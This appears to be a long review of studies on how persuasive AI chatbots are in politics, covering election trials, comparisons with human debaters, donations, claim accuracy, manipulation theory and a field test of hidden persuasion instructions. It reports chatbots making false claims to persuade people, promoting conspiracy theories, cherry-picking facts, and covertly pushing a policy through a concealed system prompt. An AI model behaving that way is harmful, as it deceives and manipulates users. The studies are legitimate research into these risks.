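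| Vote | Participants | Shift on the 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | 1.5 to 3.9 among opponents who discussed policy |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 among opponents |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 among opponents |
| Massachusetts psychedelics measure, 2024 | 501 | about 10 to 23, depending on the group |

In Canada and Poland, roughly 10% of the people who initially intended to vote for the other candidate also changed their stated vote.

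Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, that the chatbot had little to add. The large effect on the ballot measure fits this explanation, since few people had followed that debate closely. Across the experiments, people who were more involved in politics also moved less, which fits too. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* likewise describes the least politically informed participants as the easiest to persuade. But one of the journal's referees asked whether the gap between countries might come from the design of the experiments, or from the difference between two-party and multi-party systems, and three elections are too few to tell.

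The American chatbots were also more effective for the Democrat than for the Republican. Chen and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on policy in their second experiment. Depending on the model, the chatbot persuaded 17% to 26% of people when it argued for the liberal position, and 8% to 12% when it argued for the conservative one. Models may be better at making the liberal case. Or the people who heard that case, who held conservative views, may have been easier to persuade, at least on the two issues in the study or among those who sign up for online surveys.

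### Advertisements

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift toward Harris as roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections, which implies that a typical advertisement shifted opinion by about one point. By that measure, the chatbot for Trump was only about one and a half times as effective as an advertisement. The fourfold figure also compares the chatbots' best result with an average for advertisements, and the two come from different experiments on different people. Lin and colleagues say more modestly that their effects weren't much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the American election.

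A fairer comparison would test chatbots and videos side by side. Chen and colleagues did this in their first experiment for one of their two issues, lower state college fees for immigrants without legal status. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the policy, and others talked to one of four chatbots that argued for it. Compared with the control group, the video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Even the least persuasive chatbot, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

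The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker. A fault in the survey showed participants a blank page instead of the advertisement, so the researchers used a result from their own earlier study, in which an advertisement had moved 9.7% of people. Adjusting for differences between the two samples lowered that estimate to 5.9%. The chatbots moved 13.6%, so their lead is 3.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 7.7 with it.

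That earlier study tested an older model, Claude 3.5, and found no significant difference between the chatbot and the advertisement. Chen and colleagues conclude that newer models are now more persuasive than advertisements, which seems right for people who sit through both the conversation and the advertisement.

But the conversations took much longer than the advertisement. The typical participant read 614 words from the chatbot and typed 68 in reply. The reading alone takes about two and a half minutes at an ordinary speed of 250 words a minute. The advertisement was more effective per minute of a voter's attention. It can also reach people who would never agree to discuss college fees with a chatbot.

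The absolute numbers also need some caution. Vargiu and Nai give less than one percentage point as a realistic estimate of how far political advertising shifts vote choices, yet a single advertisement shifted opinion on college fees by 13.5 points. This is probably because most people have weaker views on college fees than on presidential candidates, and because participants watched the whole video and answered immediately. Those conditions helped the chatbots as well. It's therefore safer to say that a chatbot conversation was about one and a half times as effective as an advertisement on the same issue than to expect either to shift opinion by 20 points in a real campaign.

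### Laypeople, champions and canvassers

The most thorough comparison with human persuaders is a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which included four experiments and 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, the researchers paired each participant with either an AI model or a human who was online at the same time, and didn't say which. The two exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes.

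They recruited four groups of human persuaders and tried hard to give them a fair chance:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 online workers, with a £10 bonus for the best tenth.
- **Tournament winners** came out of a separate four-round contest, in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth, and 87 took part.
- **Elite debaters** had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four of the 56 were world champions. They chose the ten proposals themselves by vote and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.
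- **Professional canvassers** were 19 employees of a British fundraising firm. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 such conversations at work.

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives each group's persuasive effect and AI's lead over it, in percentage points on the 0 to 100 scale:

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead | 95% interval for the lead |
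|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The debaters were 3.6 points more persuasive than random online workers, so skill helps, but AI's lead over the debaters was even larger. AI also won over more opponents. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

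The researchers estimated each person's effect separately to check whether the average hid a few people who were more persuasive than AI. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's. Because most people held too few conversations for a reliable individual score, the researchers adjusted each estimate toward the group's average, which could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance would produce if people and AI were equally persuasive.

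The contest took place over text, which favored the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, and over text they did slightly worse than the tournament winners, who had never canvassed for a living. The software also disabled copying and pasting, to stop people from using AI-written text, and persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with prepared answers would be faster. All the pairs were strangers, and a message from a friend may be more persuasive than anything in the experiment.

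Hackenburg and colleagues cite some evidence that the medium matters less than one might think. In recent political messaging studies, video was only slightly more persuasive than text. But no one has yet run a similar comparison with doorstep conversations.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The AI's lead might shrink if people could learn from the AI that beat them, as players of chess and other board games have done. Hackenburg and colleagues brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could talk to the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, along with how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

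The debaters changed their approach, writing messages that were 19% longer and making 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may be due to chance. The gap between the debaters and the AI, measured within the same experiment each time, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because the table averages the AI's results over all three experiments.) Since the debaters gained only about a point, part of the narrowing is probably due to a slightly weaker result for the AI the second time.

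The researchers then shortened and slowed the AI's replies to match the debaters, who had averaged about 54 words and 95 seconds per message.

Models follow such length limits only loosely, so the researchers recalculated the target every day:

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, when it should average 54. The target for the second half is then (54 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 48 words. The method worked well, and the final average was 55 words.

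With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the slower AI lasted about as long, at 6.4 turns compared with 6.5, so impatience doesn't explain the drop. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute it mainly to the AI making fewer claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

The coached debaters' results are a reason to doubt that the number of claims is the whole explanation. Their increase of 1.6 claims per conversation was a 54% improvement, from about three to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many claims as they did but was no more persuasive. When the researchers statistically compared people and AI, including the slowed AI, at equal numbers of claims, people were 1.4 points more persuasive, though the interval just included zero. Perhaps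 the debaters chose better claims, or each extra claim adds less than the one before.

The experiment also changed the speed and length of replies together, so it can't show which mattered more. A campaign that openly offers voters a chatbot has no reason to limit either. But an instant reply of almost 300 words would give away an AI posing as a person in a messaging app. To pass as human, it might have to give up most of its advantage in each conversation, although it could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

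### When a conversation adds little

A chatbot can answer objections and adapt to the person it is talking to, and many people assume that this is what makes it persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested that assumption and found little support for it. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans, one on immigration and the other on how far teachers' political views belong in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways:

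- a single general message
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which it asked questions that might lead people to find their own reasons to change their minds

The general message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all had similar effects, although Argyle and colleagues had predicted that each method would work better than the one before it. Opinion moved by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points across the methods. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about two points, so any benefit from conversation or tailoring was probably smaller than that.

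This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 UK trials, where conversations were clearly more persuasive than a single message from the same model. The conversations may have differed in how much information they gave people. Argyle and colleagues' conversations lasted a few minutes at most, and GPT-4 made much the same arguments in all four conditions, so the direct conversation may have contained little that the single message left out. The motivational interview offered no new information, and it did worst. If that is the explanation, a conversation helps mainly because it gives the chatbot time to say more, and a campaign could get some of the benefit from a good leaflet.

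AI also looks less impressive when somebody argues back. In *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people judged each debate without knowing who had written which side. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among the 21 debaters. It scored higher than the humans for clarity, confidence and formality, but about the same for evidence, originality and how convincing it was.

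The model is older than most of those in the 2026 contest, which probably explains part of the difference. The task was also harder, because a skilled debate opponent points out what the AI omits. In a persuasion trial, the AI can leave out whatever weakens its case, and the only opposition comes from a member of the public who may know little about the subject. Voters in a contested election are somewhere between the two, since they hear from both sides but rarely in the same conversation. None of the trials that measured large effects on opinion gave participants a second chatbot to argue the other side.

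### How long the change lasts

Lin and colleagues report that about 34% of the effect in the American election experiment remained after 41 days. In the UK trials, about half remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The longest follow-up comes from the 2026 contest. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. These are the effects for the people who returned, in percentage points:

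| Persuader | Straight after the conversation | Five to ten months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI had lost about 85% of its effect. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, although its interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as AI's. AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than people, perhaps only because its effect was larger to begin with. The two effects could have faded at the same rate, since that would leave the human effect at about 1.1 points, which is well within the interval.

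The fading seems to slow over time. In the American experiment, the effect faded over the first 41 days at a rate that would halve it about every 26 days. At that rate, less than a tenth of one percent of the effect would have remained after ten months, but 14% remained in the contest. The two studies used different models and subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the change disappears quickly while a small part lasts. A campaign would therefore get far more from a conversation in the last weeks before an election than from one the previous winter.

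The weak human result is a little surprising, because earlier field experiments found that long conversations with canvassers could durably change political attitudes. Those canvassers spoke in person, and on subjects such as prejudice, where a personal story may be more persuasive than in a typed exchange about policy. The follow-up also measured the effect of a single conversation. Someone who talks to the same chatbot every week might keep more of the change in opinion, or might start to ignore the chatbot's arguments.

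### From opinions to actions

Campaigns usually need people to act, for example by voting, giving money or signing a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured actions as well as opinions. Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

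Compared with a neutral conversation, the chatbot raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It had a smaller effect on donations. In the first experiment, people gave about 8 pence more of their bonus payment to the organisation. Participants could also raise extra donations by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The chatbot added 2.3 clicks, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

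The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effect on support for the petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (*r* = 0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

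These results can't rule out a link, because there are so few data points. With 15 combinations, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the range is wider still with eight strategies. The results for individual strategies are more informative. The instruction to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions, as in the UK trials, but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, getting them to agree to small steps first gained 20.6, and letting the model combine all the techniques gained 23.7.

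Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, but it gained signatures mostly among people who already did. Political scientists call the first effect persuasion and the second *mobilisation*. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons can't become much more opposed, and may only need a reason to sign today. A trial that measures only opinions would miss mobilisation, so it could underestimate what a chatbot can do for a campaign with many inactive supporters. It could also overestimate the value of a large shift in opinion if the people who shift don't act on it.

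The last experiment in the 2026 contest compared how well AI and people raise money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

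People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The interval for the 14.7 pence difference is 11.3 to 18.1, so there is little doubt that the AI raised more. It is less certain that the AI was over three times as effective, because the canvassers' effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

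Giving up part of a £1 bonus is easier than setting up a monthly payment from one's own bank account, the sort of commitment charities want most, and signing a petition is much easier than voting. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated. That may not matter much to a charity or petition organiser that already has the money or signature, but a candidate needs the effect to last until election day, and much of it may be gone by then.

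## Are the persuasive arguments true, and when does persuasion become manipulation?

Chatbots persuade partly by making many factual claims, which people have little chance to check during a conversation. Most of the claims in the UK trials were accurate, but several methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot can also mislead people without saying anything false.

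### How accurate the claims are

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search score each of the 466,769 claims from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. On a sample of claims, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. That is good enough to compare conditions, though some individual scores will be wrong.

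The instruction to provide information, which had worked best at persuading people, also increased the share of inaccurate claims, especially in the two most persuasive models:

| Model | Inaccurate claims with the information instruction | Inaccurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 38% | 22% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 28% | 18% |

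GPT-4.5's figures differ so much between the two studies that neither looks like a fixed property of the model. Newer or larger models weren't necessarily more accurate. In the second study, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims about as often as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and about 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier.

Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model cut the open models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

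Those percentages understate the increase in inaccurate claims, because the total number of claims also rose, from 5.6 in the average conversation to 22.5 in the most persuasive ones. Inaccurate claims rose from about one per conversation to nearly seven. Accurate claims rose from about five to about 16, so participants also got more true information.

But models can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Among the open models given the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

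Accuracy may also depend on which side a chatbot argues for. In all three countries where they ran election experiments, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing candidates. The models may have learned less accurate material about the right-wing candidates, or those candidates' campaigns may have made more false claims for the models to repeat. If the model used to check the claims leaned left, it could also have exaggerated the gap. The extra inaccuracy didn't make the chatbot for Trump more persuasive than the one for Harris.

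### Do false claims persuade people?

The more persuasive chatbots may have been less accurate because false claims are themselves persuasive, since invented evidence can fit an argument better than real evidence. Alternatively, the false claims may be a side effect of asking for many facts. A model may run out of well-documented ones and continue with plausible text, much as the steered model in Tam's experiment produced quotations that nobody seems to have said.

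Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims are a by-product. When they told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was 0.7 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. However, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of what fabrication can do. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims also had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims.

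The 2026 contest with human experts supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If only true claims persuaded people, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. The gap between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only 13 groups, but accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

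Participants didn't seem to notice which claims were inaccurate. After each conversation, they rated how far their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in the ratings. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

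A direct test would vary only the accuracy of the claims. Researchers could have a model draft many claims for one side, check them all, and then randomly assign participants to conversations that use either only true claims or a fixed share of false ones. The two sets of claims would have to match in number, length and topic. If both versions persuaded people equally well, falsehood would be a by-product rather than a cause of the persuasion. The closest research so far is on conspiracy theories.

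### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory that each participant believed. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still there two months later. This challenged the view, once held by many psychologists, that facts are nearly useless against conspiracy theories because believers want to believe them. A later experiment with nearly 1,000 people, summarised by ScienceUpFirst, found that such conversations work whether people think they are talking to a human or to an AI. The follow-up *Just the Facts* showed that the chatbot did much worse when it couldn't use evidence.

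Evidence is scarce just after a shocking event, when new conspiracy theories spread fastest. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The 1,514 participants all held conspiratorial views about one of these events. Compared with an unrelated chat, a debunking conversation with a language model lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100 in both experiments, while a list of the known facts lowered it by only about one point.

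So little was known about Trump's attacker that the chatbot relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories. It spent more of its replies urging caution while information was missing and asking people what would count as evidence. The longer-term results were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump two months later, people who had been through the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden. But the conversation about Kirk made no difference to beliefs about a later attack on a church in Michigan, although it slightly reduced belief in conspiracies in general.

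According to MIT Sloan, the 2024 team had warned that the same technology could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, then talked with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to lie in every experiment except the third.

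| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

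"False" here means a score below 40, a stricter test than in the UK trials, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.2 isn't in the table because it mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, lowering belief by 14 points.

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, unless it had to stick to accurate claims. In the first two experiments, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it. People who chose a theory they found half-plausible may have given those ratings because they enjoyed hearing that they were right. If a chatbot convinces someone, that is poor evidence that its claims are true, because the same chatbot with different instructions could have convinced that person of the opposite.

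Arguing for the truth still had some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth experiment, participants also drafted a social media post and said how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation promoting it, that share rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, and even those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they believe privately, although nobody published these posts.

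False beliefs were also easy to undo, at least immediately. In the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the chatbot's false claims and left people about 6 points less convinced of the theory than they were at the start. People also learned from it that the chatbot had misled them, which someone deceived by a chatbot in ordinary life might never find out.

In the third experiment, telling GPT-4o to be accurate barely changed how many relevant claims it made (about 12 per conversation), but cut the effect of promoting a conspiracy from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model argued against the theory. When it argued for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard model's. So for these mostly false theories, false claims seem to have accounted for roughly a third of the persuasion. This estimate is uncertain because the model may have argued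 for theories more often when they were easier to defend, and the instruction may have made its tone more cautious.

This is compatible with the UK results. Most policy questions have plenty of facts on both sides, so a chatbot arguing about tax or housing gains little by making things up. Someone defending a false account of the moon landing has fewer good facts to use, but even there, most of the persuasive effect remained when most of the falsehoods were gone. Costello and colleagues describe this as *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements, for example by leaving out context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a connection.

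### When does persuasion become manipulation?

Paltering is hard to classify because it uses facts, as honest argument does. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their state should raise the minimum wage, and the company that runs it has told it to support the rise. The chatbot replies with fifteen true statements about pay, poverty and staff turnover, and leaves out every study that found job losses. Philosophical accounts of manipulation disagree about whether the chatbot has manipulated the user.

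On one account, manipulation works by *deceiving* people. Jones and Bergen treat deception as one type of manipulation and define it as inducing false beliefs. None of the fifteen statements is false, so the reply passes a fact-check, but whether it deceives depends on what the user infers from it. If the user comes away thinking that no serious study has found job losses, the reply has caused a false belief. If the user concludes only that the rise is a good idea, it is much harder to say that they have been deceived, because that conclusion depends partly on values.

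On a related view, manipulation is trickery, an attempt to get someone to break what the manipulator regards as the norms for belief, desire or emotion. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. The account is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may not regard anything as a norm, so the question would have to be about the company. Its managers are tricking the user if they hide the studies on job losses while thinking that a sensible voter should weigh them, but not if they sincerely think the studies are worthless.

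A second approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising, which is supposed to change what people do without their thinking about it. By that standard, the minimum wage reply is not manipulative, because it works by giving the user reasons to consider. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) points out that the standard would also excuse guilt trips and emotional blackmail, which most people would call manipulative.

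Other writers call persuasion manipulative when it exploits a weakness. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) use this idea to distinguish rational from manipulative persuasion in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. Rational persuasion provides relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative persuasion exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to undermine a person's ability to decide for themselves. They argue that manipulation harms people's autonomy even when the outcome is good, whereas rational persuasion can be harmful only through its results.

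The one-sided reply fits both descriptions. It provides relevant facts, but El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the ways AI persuasion can do harm, because it directs attention away from facts that may matter more. They admit their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", and Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of a case with no clear line.

Whether this is manipulation may depend on why making many claims persuades people, which the trials haven't settled. If each fact gives the user a little more reason to support the rise, the chatbot is informing them, though incompletely, but if the length of the list impresses them, it is exploiting a mental shortcut. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that long, instant replies may leave people less opportunity to think of objections, which would also exploit a weakness. The same fifteen facts might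 therefore be manipulative in a rapid chat but acceptable in a leaflet that someone can read twice.

The last account defines manipulation as *hidden influence*. In a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as especially influential, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum say that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. On this account, the setting matters more than the words. If the chatbot is on a campaign's website under the heading "Ask us why we support the rise", users know it is arguing for the campaign's side. If it is a general assistant that people take to be neutral, they can see the facts it gives but not the instruction it followed in choosing them. This account doesn't explain why nagging and peer pressure, which are obvious to everyone, still seem manipulative.

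In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) describes a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion but deliberately leaves out a true fact that might count against it, fearing that the fact will mislead the listener. He calls this *rational manipulation* if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. He thinks it is usually wrong because the listener hasn't agreed to it and would want to judge all the relevant evidence. People expect one-sidedness from politicians and salespeople, so omissions by a chatbot that openly campaigns generally wouldn't count as rational manipulation, but omissions by a supposedly neutral assistant would. A company that doesn't care whether its conclusion is true falls outside Breakey's definition, but he doesn't think that makes its behaviour acceptable.

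Breakey also allows for a lack of space, since someone with only a minute to speak can reasonably use it on their best points. That excuse gets weaker as a discussion gets longer, and it is very weak for a chatbot that makes 37 claims in 15 minutes.

Of these accounts, hidden influence and Breakey's version of it seem the most useful for one-sided facts, because they depend on whether the user knew that the chatbot was arguing for a side, which people can check. Rational manipulation fails Breakey's "sunlight test" because it stops working once the listener understands it. Researchers could run that test as an experiment by telling half the participants beforehand that the chatbot will leave out the main evidence against its position, then measuring how much of the persuasive effect remains.

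## How much persuasion happens when people use chatbots in everyday life?

In almost every trial that found a large effect on opinion, researchers made sure that participants had a persuasive conversation. In everyday life, most people use a chatbot for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet or planning a trip, and it can't change their view of an issue such as the minimum wage unless the conversation turns to it.

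### Receiving a message and accepting it

Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, amount to a multiplication:

average effect on the public = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those people

A survey experiment measures a chatbot's effect on people recruited to talk to it, whereas a campaign has to pay to reach people. In a 2025 exercise, Chen and colleagues estimated that cost by buying advertisements from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that invited people to talk to a chatbot. About $200 of advertising produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, but less than 1% of the people who saw that offer (73 of 8,253) sent a second message.

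In the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 5 percentage points, measured five weeks later. If the conversations on Meta worked equally well, persuading each voter would cost $53 to $74, compared with the researchers' estimate of $100 for online video advertisements.

That comparison favors the chatbot. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest guess, 1%, for their $100 estimate for the video, but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect. If the video keeps 14% of its effect, the cost per persuaded voter is about $7. If the chatbot also keeps only 14%, its cost per persuaded voter rises from $74 to about $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge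 that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who arrived through Meta engaged less than paid survey-takers did.

### An eight-week field experiment

A company with millions of chatbot users could promote a policy to them without paying for their attention, by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the chatbot to argue for the policy whenever the subject comes up. Velez and colleagues built their own assistant to test the effect of such an instruction. Like commercial products, it had web search, voice conversations and file uploads. It ran on two commercially available models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

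The researchers emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled in the summer of 2026. Those who already used another chatbot could carry over a summary of their preferences to the new assistant. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid people to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

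In August the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Stealth** (1,422 people) had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income.
- **Control** (1,106 people) had the same assistant without those instructions.
- **Single conversation** (632 people) had the unmodified assistant for eight weeks, then one openly persuasive chat about basic income in the final survey.

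A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Velez and colleagues chose this topic because persuasion had a good chance of working. Few Americans hold firm opinions about it, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. People in the AI industry have also shown interest in it, so a company might want to promote it.

The assistant's hidden instructions were to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. A second model checked for forced remarks and deleted some before the user saw them. Participants received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

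After eight weeks, opinions in the stealth group had moved toward the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (SD), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 SD, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.41. In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, stealth persuasion shifted the result by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 that includes zero, while the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points. The researchers also asked about basic income every week, and detected no effect in any of those surveys and no sign of one building up over time.

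### Why the effect was so small

Part of the explanation is that many users never saw the argument. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's 92,308 conversations.

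The 0.034 SD figure is the *effect of assignment*, averaged over everyone in the stealth group, including people who never saw an argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, the researchers divided it by how much assignment increased exposure. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than 60% because conversations that only mentioned basic income didn't count.

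0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.067 SD

The published figure is 0.068, because the researchers divided unrounded numbers. The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions affected opinions only through those conversations.

Rarity explains only part of the roughly tenfold gap between the two kinds of persuasion. Half the people were not reached, which accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of five comes from a weaker effect on those who were reached, whose views moved less than a fifth as far as those of people in the overt conversation.

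The models were able to shift opinion more than this. In a separate test with 1,000 people, an open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

In a typical stealth conversation where basic income came up, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The average person in the stealth group had about 2.2 such conversations, so they read about 120 words about basic income in eight weeks. If every word had counted equally, that should still have produced an effect of about 0.20 SD, more than half that of the overt chat. A passing remark probably persuades less per word than a sustained argument that answers the user's objections.

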